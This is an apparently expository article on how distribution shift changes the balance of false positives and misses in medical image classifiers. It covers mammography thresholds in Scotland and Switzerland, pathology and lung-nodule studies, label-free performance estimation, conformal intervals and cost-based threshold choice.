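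The rarity of the target may also contribute. Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar images drift towards the best guess a model could make without seeing the image, which for a rare target is "background". If 8.6% of training pixels are shadow, that guess has log-odds of −2.4. If an unfamiliar city then weakens the evidence in every pixel by 15%, a shadow pixel with log-odds of 3 drops by 0.8, close to the average fall of 0.85 that Mittal and colleagues measured. A background pixel at −5 rises by only 0.4 and stays far from the threshold. Drift could therefore lower the scores of real shadows and slightly shift those of the background without creating false shadows.

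This explanation does not fit MAMNet well. MAMNet's loss gave extra weight to the rarer class, which should bring the blind guess closer to even odds and weaken the lean. Yet when Phoenix was left out of training, its error area on shadow pixels rose by 0.26, about twice the average for all networks and cities. Drift also does not explain the fake-image detectors' results if their training sets held as many fakes as real images, because the blind guess would then favour neither answer.

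A study could separate some of these causes by scanning the same patients on an old and a new scanner and having one team mark both sets of scans. The lesions and the annotation rules would stay the same, so any change in misses or false positives would come from the scanner.

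## Evidence from hospital practice and systems in use

Developers usually fix a product's threshold before they sell it. If a customer's machine produces images that score higher than the developer's, as in the earlier example of a scanner that raised every score, the errors shift toward false positives. If the images score lower, the errors shift toward false negatives. The best records of this come from breast screening, because screening services take large numbers of similar images and later learn which women had cancer.

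### A software update in Scotland

Mia, a program from the company Kheiron, gives each set of mammograms (breast X-rays) a score from 0 to 1. It recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score is at least 0.1117, its preset threshold. The table shows how Mia performed on stored images from 45,444 screening visits to NHS Grampian, the public health service in north-east Scotland, between 2016 and 2019. Its recommendations did not affect anyone's care. The service found cancer at 303 of these visits.

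| | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Recall rate (%) | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 98.3 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 5 | 21,631 |
| Mia, local thresholds | 91.4 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 26 | 5,619 |
| First human reader | 86.1 | 95.2 | 5.4 | 42 | 2,185 |

At the preset threshold, Kheiron's mammogram classifier, Mia, would have recalled nearly half of the women. The problem was the threshold, because Mia ranked the mammograms well, with an AUC of 0.95. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on machines from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic model that Grampian used.

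New thresholds based on local data removed about 16,000 false alarms but led to 21 more missed cancers, or roughly 760 fewer false alarms for each additional missed cancer. Mia's recall rate was still above the 9% allowed under British screening standards.

The local data contained a second shift. At first Kheiron set a single local threshold of 0.2938 for all five X-ray machines. Four of the machines received a software upgrade during the study period, each on a different date, while Mia stayed the same. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new software. Mia therefore needed two thresholds, 0.2712 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images taken after it.

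This is unusually good evidence that a change in how images look can cause false positives. Each machine's recall rate jumped at the time of its own upgrade, so a change in the women being screened is an unlikely explanation. The human readers serve as a control, and the upgrade didn't make the images harder for them to read. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, and specificity was 95.1% before and 95.6% after.

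Mia's sensitivity probably rose along with its recall rate, but only 66 of the 450 cancers in the full data came after the upgrade, too few to measure a small change in misses.

### Scanners from other manufacturers

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Kheiron, studied the same problem with their own network in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on images from Hologic machines, then applied it to images from three other manufacturers. According to their replies in the *Peer Review File* (2023), the AUC was about 0.89 on all the scanners.

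The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The last column shows the index after the researchers rescaled the scores from each new scanner to match the distribution of scores on the Hologic machines. This rescaling requires no labels.

| Scanner | Country | Index at the old threshold | Index after rescaling |
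|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Siemens | UK | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GE | UK | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Youden's index fell by more than half on the Giotto machines at the old threshold. The index doesn't show the direction of the error, because it treats sensitivity and specificity alike. If the scores were normally distributed, as in the earlier examples, an index of 0.30 would mean that one of the two was about 99% and the other about 30%. On the Siemens and GE machines, the balance between sensitivity and specificity also changed, but the index didn't reflect this because a gain in one offset the loss in the other.

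One of the journal's reviewers objected that the data came from two countries, so differences between the women could be confused with differences between the scanners. This matters most for the Giotto result, because only those images came from Hungary. In a further test that avoids this problem, Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened images from the Hologic machines to imitate a software update, and the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed immediately.

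In Switzerland, an unfamiliar machine shifted the errors in the opposite direction. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the commercial program ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a screening programme that used three kinds of machine. The program scores each case from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose a shared threshold of 23, which gave the highest Youden's index across all the mammograms, and then chose a separate threshold for each machine.

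| Machine | Median score, all cases | Median score, cancers found by screening | Sensitivity / specificity at 23 (%) | Own threshold | Sensitivity / specificity at own threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mammomat Inspiration | 10 | 75 | 90.5 / 76.9 | 37 | 87.8 / 87.6 |
| GE Senographe Pristina | 8 | 74 | 90.5 / 77.6 | 30 | 90.5 / 83.1 |
| Philips MicroDose L50 | 3 | 28 | 65.7 / 95.4 | 16 | 77.1 / 92.0 |

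Scores on the Philips machine were low for women with and without cancer. At the shared threshold, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers imaged on that machine, while the radiologists who read the same mammograms missed two. According to the manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the Philips machine was probably the least represented in the training images of the three machines compared.

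An unfamiliar machine can therefore raise the scores, as in Scotland, or lower them, as in Switzerland. The Swiss result also goes against the rule of thumb from the held-out hospitals and cities that misses come from a change in the target, because misses rose on one of the three machines even though the women and their cancers were similar across all three.

The sensitivity of 65.7% is based on only 35 cancers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 81%. Each screening site used one kind of machine at a time, so some of the difference between machines could come from the sites, although the gap in scores remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and family history. They chose the threshold using the Swiss mammograms rather than carrying it over from development, so the result shows that even a local threshold can fail on one machine if it is set for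 several together.

In absolute numbers, false alarms on the Philips machine still outnumbered misses, by about 265 to 12.

A separate threshold raised sensitivity on the Philips machine to 77.1%, still well below the sensitivity on the other two machines. Blum and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to stop using such a program on certain machines.

Some comparisons find little difference between scanners. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, trained a network on 217,672 mammograms from an American collection and tested it at a fixed threshold on images from six scanner models. Only the GE Senographe Pristina stood out, with significantly lower sensitivity on its images.

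This finding rests on 19 positive images, some of which may show the same woman. The Pristina supplied only about 0.2% of the images, so the network had seen few examples from it, and such a shortage tends to cause misses. But Kundu and colleagues can't distinguish this effect from chance. In the Swiss programme, ProFound AI found 19 of the 21 cancers on the same model of scanner, so the Pristina does not cause misses in all detection software.

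Thresholds remain a problem for newer products. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. That trial, too, revealed a shift that required new thresholds.

### Skin markers and implants

The images from a single machine also vary. Before taking a mammogram, staff may stick a small metal marker on the skin, a triangle over a lump that can be felt or a circle over a mole. Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, trained a network to classify mammograms as normal or positive, counting those with benign findings as positive. They used a single threshold, chosen so that sensitivity and specificity were equal over the whole test set. The network classified images with triangular markers as positive almost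 regardless of what else they showed, so its specificity on them was extremely low. Specificity was also substantially lower on images with breast implants or devices such as pacemakers.

The markers probably misled the network for the same reason that grass can mislead a cow classifier. In the whole collection, triangles appeared in 7.7% of the mammograms with findings but only 1.3% of the normal ones. By the odds rule, a triangle alone multiplies the odds of a finding by about six. A network that learned this association would raise false alarms at a clinic where staff used triangles for a purpose unrelated to findings.

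Implants need a different explanation. They were slightly less common in mammograms with findings (2.2%) than in normal ones (3.0%), so a learned link between implants and findings would have lowered the scores. Implants are large and bright, and the network may have mistaken something about them for a lesion. A new threshold for images with implants or triangles would solve only part of the problem, because the AUC was lower for both, at 0.72 with implants and 0.79 with triangles, against 0.86 overall.

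### Breast-tissue slides at another hospital

In breast screening, setting a new threshold usually recovered much of the lost performance, but Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*. They trained classifiers on 547 microscope slides of breast tissue, using features from four foundation models for tissue images. In one task, triage, the classifier clears benign slides and flags any with cancer or atypical cells, which are abnormal but not yet cancerous.

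The researchers set the threshold so that the classifiers flagged at least 94% of the slides with atypical cells or cancer. At that threshold, specificity on the original collection was 0.48 to 0.53, depending on the foundation model, so pathologists could skip about half of the benign slides. The researchers then used the same threshold on 118 slides from a hospital in Granada, Spain, 50 of which were benign. Sensitivity held, but specificity fell to between 0.00 and 0.07, so even the best classifier cleared only three or four of the benign slides. On a public collection from another country, which they tested with one foundation model, specificity fell from 0.50 to 0.22.

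The loss came from the benign slides in Granada, whose scores had moved towards those of lesions by 0.41 to 0.97 standard deviations. Three findings point to the way the hospital produced its images:

- A simple classifier could tell small patches of the Granada slides from the original ones perfectly, even when the patches showed only fat, which carries no information about the disease.
- The features of the benign slides had shifted almost exactly along the direction that separated the two sources.
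- The mix of cases did not explain the change. After the researchers reweighted the original collection to match Granada's mix, the AUC for benign against atypical slides was 0.77 to 0.83, but in Granada it was 0.45 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

Hernandez and colleagues tried several corrections. Matching the mean and spread of each feature to the original collection, or removing the direction that separated the sources and retraining, raised specificity by only 0.02 to 0.05 for three of the four foundation models. For the fourth, specificity rose more, but sensitivity fell to 0.87 and 0.89. Adjusting the colours of the images met the researchers' target with two of the four models, but on the public collection it lowered specificity from 0.22 to 0.15.

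A new threshold based on 100 local slides did not restore the original performance either. In Scotland, women with cancer still scored higher than most women without cancer, so a higher threshold could separate them. In Granada, the scores of benign and atypical slides overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. A hospital therefore has to check the ranking as well as the threshold, which requires labelled cases.

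The decision rule also affected individual errors. With all four foundation models, the classifiers called one invasive cancer benign when they chose the most probable class. Using the triage threshold instead caught this cancer in most runs with three of the models.

The Granada sample is small, with only 15 atypical slides. A pathologist also chose each slide to show a single type of tissue, so the results may differ on ordinary slides.

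### Lung nodules: wrong sizes and missed detections

A program can also find a target but measure it wrongly. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, examined both kinds of error in a network that finds lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans. The scanner's software turns raw measurements into an image using a filter called a kernel, which can make the image softer or sharper. Soliman compared soft and sharp versions of the same scans, so the patient and the raw measurements were identical.

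Across 155 nodules, the measured diameter changed by an average of 0.27 mm. Doctors use cut-offs of 6 and 8 mm to decide on follow-up, so even this small change moved eight of the nodules (5.2%) into another size category. In a larger set, 12% of nodules of 6 to 10 mm changed category, and no larger ones did. The changes had no consistent direction, so some patients would have had more follow-up than they needed and others less.

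The network's confidence that a nodule was present did not change significantly with the kernel. However, the comparison included only nodules that the network had found in both versions of the scan, so it provides little evidence about missed nodules.

Soliman therefore also altered other scans, changing one property at a time. Added noise, which imitates a lower X-ray dose, reduced the network's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect the measured size. Changing the kernel affected the measured size but not the confidence. Even with added noise, the network rarely missed a nodule entirely, so these results suggest that it might miss small nodules but do not show how often.

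A hospital may not notice such a change. In Grampian, the information stored with each image revealed the software upgrade. But Soliman found that the kernel label can read "STANDARD" for images reconstructed in different ways, although four simple pixel measurements could usually distinguish them.

### Incidents outside medicine

In October 2025, a system that searches camera footage for guns raised an alarm over a student's bag of crisps at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. School security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and asked the police for help. Officers handcuffed and searched the student and found no weapon.

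A possible example of the opposite error comes from road safety. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance software that relies on cameras. The agency had received reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

Neither case gives an error rate. A false alarm at one school could be the system's only one in a year or one of thousands, and four crashes cannot be converted to a rate without the distance the cars drove in fog and glare. Calculating the false positive rate would require both a reliable count of false alarms and the number of harmless scenes the system examined.

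The cause is uncertain too. A car's software may fail to detect a pedestrian, or it may detect the pedestrian and respond too late. Only the first is a miss by the classifier. Glare and fog are plausible examples of distribution shift, but whether they are depends on how many such images the network trained on. The incident at the school began with a software mistake and led to a police search because people failed to communicate.

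Incident reports also over-represent whichever error is easier to notice. When a gun detector misses a weapon, the error goes unnoticed unless someone later finds or uses the weapon, whereas a person checks every alarm. Reports on driving systems can have the opposite bias, because a missed pedestrian may lead to a crash and an investigation, while most needless braking goes unreported.

### Why misses go unrecorded

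In many hospitals, people mainly check the cases the software flags. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% reads 10,000 images, 100 of which contain the target. It would correctly flag 80 images, wrongly flag 495, and miss 20 that contain the target. People who checked only the flagged images could correct the 495 false alarms but would not see the 20 misses.

| | Contains the target | Does not | Total |
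|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then checked | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged, not checked | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

The staff will discover all 495 false alarms and none of the 20 misses, so the classifier will appear from their records to make only one kind of error. If a new scanner then lowers the scores, false alarms will fall and misses will rise, but the classifier will appear to have improved. Spot checks of unflagged images find few misses when targets are rare. If the staff checked 500 of these images at random, they would find about one miss.

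Screening programmes can partly remedy this, because cancer registries and later visits show which women turned out to have cancer. In Grampian, Mia's sensitivity of 91.4% covers only cancers that the screening service found at the time. Doctors diagnosed another 138 cancers between screening rounds in women whom the service had cleared, and Mia would have flagged 47 of them. Including these 138 cancers lowers its sensitivity to 73.5%.

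The clinical team looked at the old mammograms again and saw no lesion in 56 of the 138 cases, so not all of the cases were errors in reading an image. Some of the tumours may have grown only after the visit. Mia still flagged 15 of those 56, either because it detected signs too faint for the readers or perhaps by chance.

The trial of Google's system shows how much measured sensitivity depends on the length of follow-up. On 115,973 mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and the system 54.1%. The first reader in Grampian had a sensitivity of 86.1%, but this was measured only against cancers that the service had found. The first readers in both studies had a specificity of 95.2%. The British readers in the Google study were probably not much worse at finding cancer than the first reader in Grampian. The longer follow-up added cancers that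 nobody had found at screening. This lowers measured sensitivity but barely affects specificity, because the women with these cancers are a tiny share of all those without a cancer diagnosis at the time.

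## Estimating the direction without labels and choosing which error to guard against

A hospital that installs a classifier soon has thousands of new images but few labels for them. It can still learn something from the number of images the classifier flags. The number flagged minus the number of true targets always equals false positives minus misses, so

change in (false positives − misses) = change in number flagged − change in number of targets.

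Suppose a classifier flags 800 of 10,000 images after a scanner change, up from 500, and the hospital knows that the disease is as common as before. The number of false positives minus the number of misses has then risen by exactly 300, whatever the scanner did to the images. The hospital cannot tell from the count whether there are 300 more false positives, or 250 more false positives and 50 fewer misses. If prevalence may have changed, the hospital cannot tell from the count alone which way the balance of errors moved.

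### From confidence to sensitivity and precision

We can estimate the two errors separately from the classifier's probabilities. Suppose they are calibrated, and the classifier scores 1,000 unlabelled images as follows, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Score | Images | Flagged | Expected targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | yes | 90 |
| 0.40 | 100 | no | 40 |
| 0.02 | 800 | no | 16 |

The 100 flagged images should contain 90 targets and 10 false positives, and the others should contain 56 misses. In general,

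estimated sensitivity = (sum of *p* over flagged images) / (sum of *p* over all images)

estimated precision = (sum of *p* over flagged images) / (number of flagged images).

Here the estimated recall is 62% and the estimated precision is 90%. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of flagged images divided by the sum of all the probabilities, which is 100 / 146, or 0.68. The ratio is below 1, so the classifier flags too few images. In segmentation, the same ratio is the volume of the mask divided by the sum of the pixel probabilities.

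The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the network's scores are calibrated. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and if a network scores every image at 0.99 or 0.01, the estimate will be almost no errors of either kind, even if the network makes many.

### Why one correction fails when the target is rare

The usual remedy is to adjust the probabilities on labelled images from the original source and apply the same adjustment to the new images. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, chosen so that average confidence (the probability of the label the classifier chose) equals accuracy. A simpler method, difference of confidences, subtracts the same amount from every confidence.

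Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* that a single confidence correction for all classes fails when the classes are imbalanced. Networks trained on few targets err mainly by missing them, so they are overconfident when they predict that an image contains no target and underconfident when they predict that it contains one.

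Suppose a classifier clears 1,900 labelled images with a confidence of 0.99 and is correct on 95% of them. It flags another 100 with a confidence of 0.80 and is correct on 90%. Subtracting 0.033 from every confidence makes the average confidence match the overall accuracy.

| | Estimated misses | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19 | 20 |
| One correction for all images | 82 | 23 |
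| Separate corrections for cleared and flagged images | 95 | 10 |
| True number | 95 | 10 |

Without a correction, the classifier seems to err no more in one direction than the other. The single correction gets the total right but more than doubles the false alarms. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each predicted class.

In segmentation, a single correction for all pixels can fail almost completely, because nearly every pixel is background that the network labels correctly, leaving little overall error to correct. Another method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled pixels above it equals the network's accuracy on those pixels, then counts how many new pixels exceed it. On artificially altered brain scans with stroke lesions, its estimate of the Dice score was off by an average of 30.4 points with one threshold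 for all pixels and 1.6 points with a threshold for each class. On prostate scans from other institutions, using separate thresholds reduced the error from 16.7 to 4.3 points.

The evidence for whole images was weaker. On skin photographs from other institutions, the class-wise version reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 7.1 to 5.8 points. This 18% improvement, reported in the abstract, was not statistically significant. The 2022 method estimated only accuracy and Dice, neither of which shows the direction of error.

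### MOVAL and its failures

The successor to this method, MOVAL, adds sensitivity and precision. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Compute a confidence score for each image or pixel from its logits. Besides the highest probability, the program can use scores such as entropy, which reflect how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.
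2. On labelled images from the original source, adjust the scores for each predicted class until the estimated measure matches the true one. Sensitivity and precision each get their own adjustment.
3. Repeat this with three combinations of score and correction, and average the resulting probabilities.
4. Apply the fixed adjustments to the new, unlabelled images and compute the measure.

The tests of MOVAL used two collections of everyday photographs, images of skin lesions, and MRI scans of the heart, prostate and brain. Of the 449 shifts in the main comparisons, only 28 came from real changes of hospital, scanner or collection. The rest were artificial alterations such as noise and blur. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, with the best earlier method's error in brackets.

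| Task | Accuracy or Dice | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 3.1 (4.9) | 15.8 (19.4) | 24.1 (27.3) |
| Heart, slice by slice | 3.4 (7.1) | 3.1 (3.1) | 7.7 (9.1) |
| Prostate and brain lesions, in 3D | 7.7 (16.1) | 10.4 (14.8) | 5.1 (9.1) |

Errors of this size can reverse the apparent direction. A network that finds 70% of a lesion with a precision of 75% marks about 7% too little. If its sensitivity is overestimated by 10.4 points and its precision underestimated by 5.1 points, it appears to mark 15% too much. MOVAL could still reveal a strong tendency to mark too little, such as a sensitivity of 40% with a precision of 80%.

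The average for the 3D tasks also obscures a serious failure. The Dice estimates were wrong by 1.7 points on artificially altered prostate scans, 1.6 on prostate scans from other institutions and 2.1 on artificially altered brain scans, but by 25.5 on brain scans from 12 other scanners. Li and colleagues found that uncorrected probabilities consistently overstate performance, and an overestimate of 25.5 points would make a Dice score of 0.40 look like about 0.65. Testing on artificially altered brain scans had not revealed this problem.

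Averaging several methods did not help here either. One class-wise method alone had an error of 16.8 points on the same 12 scanners, but a hospital without labels could not have known to choose it.

The sensitivity estimate is particularly weak at accounting for confident misses, where the network gives a target pixel a very low target probability. The formula counts each missed pixel only by that probability, so a tumour pixel scored at 0.01 adds one hundredth of a pixel to the estimated misses. The same problem limited the confidence cut-off for shadows. In segmentation, MOVAL does not calibrate the background class, because doing so destabilised the results. If a new scanner makes tumours look like ordinary tissue, the estimated sensitivity could stay high while the true sensitivity falls sharply.

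No method can detect every shift without labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that label-free estimates commonly assume that the correct label for a given image stays the same. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which only the labels change, not the images. Unlabelled images then contain no trace of the shift. This would happen if a hospital adopted a stricter definition of a lesion.

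Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustments may not transfer. They recommend a small labelled sample when the shift is severe, and manual review when the different confidence scores disagree or the estimated prevalence differs from that of the original images. They also warn against relying on the precision estimate when targets are extremely rare, which is when false alarms are likely to outnumber misses. Class-wise correction only partly reduces the estimates' sensitivity to prevalence. When the test images came only from the two rarest of ten classes, it reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

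### Identifying the kind of shift

If a hospital knew that only the prevalence had changed, it could calculate the new balance of errors from the old sensitivity and specificity. If it knew that only the look of the images had changed and prevalence had not, the number of flags would give the net direction. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a way to distinguish these cases without labels on the new images:

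1. Compare the classifier's outputs on the new images with its outputs on a labelled reference set. Separately, compare general image features from a network trained without disease labels.
2. If either comparison finds a shift, estimate the new prevalence on the assumption that nothing else has changed.
3. Resample the reference set to that prevalence and compare the image features again. If they now match, report a prevalence shift.
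4. If the features still differ, the look of the images or the mix of patients has changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but match now, report a mixed shift, and otherwise report a covariate shift alone.

The two comparisons in the first step are suited to detecting different kinds of shift. On 1,000 chest X-rays, comparing image features detected every change in scanner mix or in the ratio of men to women, but only 65% of prevalence shifts. Comparing the classifier's outputs was better at detecting those.

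Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 images, or 250 mammography exams, it correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and about 75% of mixed shifts. They created the shifts by resampling existing collections, for example by raising the share of X-rays from one of two scanners from 42% to 75%. Images from a machine the developers had never seen could be a harder test.

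The last step could go wrong when a scanner raises all the scores. In the earlier example, half of the images contained the target, and a new scanner raised every score by 0.5, which made the prevalence appear to be 68%. If the program resampled the reference set to about 68% prevalence, the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions would shrink from about 12 percentage points to 5. With 500 images, a 5-point gap would probably not be statistically significant. The program would then report a mixed shift even though the prevalence had not changed. An engineer who corrected for the supposed new prevalence would cause more false positives.

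### Volume intervals with unequal margins

A developer can measure the direction of error beforehand and allow for it, rather than estimate it on new images. Alijani and colleagues do this for the volumes of brain-tumour tissues, using conformal prediction, which turns past errors into an interval meant to contain the true value a chosen share of the time, here 90%.

On 66 calibration patients, they measure how far the true volume fell below the network's low estimate and, separately, how far it rose above its high one. Patients whose scans resemble those from the new hospitals count for more. The 95th percentile of each distance becomes a margin, so that about 5% of true volumes should fall outside on each side. The interval is

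[low estimate − g₁ × lower margin, high estimate + g₂ × upper margin].

The factors g₁ and g₂, which multiply the lower and upper margins, are never below 1 and depend on the surplus and deficit of each tissue in a validation set of 30 other patients. The network marked far too much oedema in those patients, so true volumes are likely to lie below the estimate, and g₁ is 1.86 while g₂ is 1.00. The rule multiplies both margins for the necrotic core by 2.54, even though this is the only tissue where misses dominate, which would suggest a larger upper margin.

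The table shows the share of 73 test patients from other institutions whose true volume fell inside the interval, and the interval's average width.

| Tissue | One shared margin | Separate margins | Separate margins with factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necrotic core | 90.4%, 3.9 ml | 87.7%, 2.8 ml | 90.4%, 3.6 ml |
| Oedema | 86.3%, 19.2 ml | 84.9%, 12.5 ml | 90.4%, 16.8 ml |
| Enhancing tumour | 100%, 5.9 ml | 89.0%, 4.8 ml | 90.4%, 5.1 ml |

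The final intervals are 12% narrower on average than those with a shared margin. All of the narrowing comes from separating the margins. The factors then widen the intervals slightly and raise coverage. With 73 patients, a coverage of 90.4% has a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 96%, so the apparent improvement in coverage over separate margins alone could be due to chance.

Alijani and colleagues report the surplus and deficit only for the validation patients, so the results do not establish that the directions persist at new hospitals. Coverage cannot show whether they persist, because widening an interval never lowers its coverage, even if the direction has changed.

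When the factors were added to the oedema estimates, only the lower limit moved, and coverage rose from 62 to 66 of the 73 patients. The true volume in those four patients must have been below the old lower limit. But about four of 73 patients should fall below a 5% limit anyway, so this is no evidence that the estimates tend to be too high.

The validation figures are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. By the published rule, a factor of 2.54 means the network missed 77% of the necrotic core on average. Even with no false positives, its average Dice score could then be at most 0.37, but Alijani and colleagues report 0.63. If the 0.63 comes from the test patients, the network missed at most 54% of their necrotic core, and the validation patients gave a poor estimate of the size of the error. Otherwise, one of the figures is probably wrong.

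The description of the training also contradicts its own equation. The branches that produce the low, middle and high estimates use the Tversky loss, a variant of soft Dice:

loss = 1 − TP / (TP + α × FP + β × FN).

A larger α penalises false positives more and should shrink the mask, while a larger β penalises false negatives more and should enlarge it. *Tversky loss function for image segmentation using 3D fully convolutional deep networks* (2017) defines the weights the same way. Alijani and colleagues state that their low branch (α = 0.3, β = 0.7) favours precision and that their high branch, with the weights swapped, favours sensitivity, but the equation implies that the low branch favours sensitivity and the high branch favours precision.

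We can estimate the size of the effect with the argument used earlier for Dice. When α and β sum to one, adding a pixel improves the expected score if the pixel's probability of being target exceeds α times the best attainable score. If that score is 0.8 for both branches, the low branch should include pixels with probabilities above 0.24 and the high branch only those above 0.56, so the low branch's mask would tend to be larger.

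Alijani and colleagues say they follow *TriadNet* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2023). Its best low branch gives false positives a weight of 0.8 and misses a weight of 0.2, as the equation requires. The simplest explanation is that the weights Alijani and colleagues published are a misprint. The coverage results can't confirm this, because the margins are fitted to whatever errors the branches make. Swapped branches would make the intervals wider but not necessarily less reliable.

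### The threshold that follows from the costs

Even a good estimate of both error rates leaves open how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Let a false alarm cost F and a miss cost M, and let *p* be the true probability that an image contains the target. Flagging the image has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and clearing it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

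p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, it is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) give the rule for any number of classes, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected loss. They caution that the rule requires the true probabilities, which softmax outputs often approximate poorly.

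Distribution shift makes this worse. The table shows the effect of a 0.01 threshold when a classifier calibrated on its original images is not calibrated on the deployment images.

| Change on the new images | Flags images whose true probability exceeds | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99 |
| All log-odds fall by 1 | 2.7% | 36 |
| All log-odds rise by 1 | 0.4% | 269 |
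| All log-odds double (overconfidence) | 9.1% | 10 |
| Prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, without correction | 0.01% | 9,801 |

The hospital still means to count a miss as 99 false alarms, but the classifier now acts as if the figure were about 10 if its log-odds are doubled, or 9,801 if they are halved. Doubling them, which makes the classifier overconfident, causes misses at a threshold of 0.01. It would do no harm at a threshold of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero and doubling doesn't change them. A user who sets a very low threshold to avoid misses therefore depends more on calibration than one who considers both errors equally bad.

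A classifier can also refer an image to a person, and it should when both labels have a higher expected loss than a human reading. If the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a miss and 0.5 for a human reading, the classifier should clear images with a predicted probability of being positive below about 0.5%, flag those above 50% and refer the rest. Both thresholds also depend on the probabilities being calibrated.

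### Missed pedestrians and missed cancers

A missed pedestrian and a missed cancer can both be fatal, but a car has more chances to correct a miss because its camera photographs the same pedestrian many times. At ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give 36 false detections an hour. If the errors were independent, the car could avoid braking for most of them by waiting for three detections in a row.

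Directional errors under a shift are correlated from one image to the next. A lamp post that resembles a person in one image will probably resemble one in the next, and a pedestrian hidden by fog may stay hidden for many images. A car also keeps moving while it waits for confirmation, covering about 14 metres each second at 50 km/h.

Needless braking can also cause harm, because the car behind may not stop in time. How much harm each error does depends on speed, distance and traffic, so a single fixed threshold is unlikely to suit every situation. The threshold can be lower for slowing down slightly than for an emergency stop, because a false alarm then does less harm.

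A tumour missed in breast screening can grow until the next screening, which may be years away. Further tests usually correct a needless recall. This favours a low threshold for recall, though the rarity of cancer limits how low it can go. At the screening visits in Grampian, the service found cancer in one woman in 150. If a missed cancer were more than 149 times as harmful as a needless recall, a rule that minimises expected harm would recall any woman whose mammogram gave no information either way.

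Real decisions imply such figures even when nobody states them. In Grampian, Mia's local thresholds avoided about 760 needless recalls for each additional cancer missed, so preferring them for that trade-off means treating a missed cancer as less harmful than about 760 needless recalls. If weighing the harms this way calls for more recalls than staff can handle, their capacity sets the threshold instead.

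### A local test

A hospital can check both errors with its own labelled cases before it relies on the classifier:

1. Set a limit for each error in advance, such as a sensitivity of at least 75% and false alarms on at most 8% of healthy patients.
2. Run the classifier on consecutive local images from every machine, without letting the results affect care.
3. Draw random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged cases, and have experts label them without seeing the classifier's answer.
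4. Scale each sample up to the group it came from, and calculate both error rates with 95% confidence intervals.
5. Accept the classifier only if the worse end of each interval is within its limit.

The fourth step matters because the two samples usually represent very different shares of the images. The earlier classifier flagged 575 of 10,000 images, including 80 targets, and missed 20 other targets. Suppose experts label 200 flagged and 500 unflagged images, and find 172 false alarms and one miss. The false positive rate is then between about 4.7% and 5.3%, well within the limit. But the total number of misses could be between about one and 105, which puts sensitivity between 43% and 99%.

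Labelling more unflagged images narrows the estimate of sensitivity only slowly. With 1,925 labelled and four misses found, sensitivity could still be as low as about 61%. Labelling mainly the images just below the threshold would find more of the misses, but it would do little to raise that lower limit, which depends on the thousands of low-scoring images that nobody has checked.

For rare targets, the hospital should therefore add cases it knows to be positive from other records, such as biopsies. If the classifier finds 80 of 100 such cases, sensitivity is between 71% and 87%. That range includes the limit of 75%, so the test is inconclusive. If it found 320 of 400, the range would be 76% to 84% and the classifier would pass. The known cases should include any that doctors missed at first, since leaving such cancers out made Mia's sensitivity look higher in Grampian.

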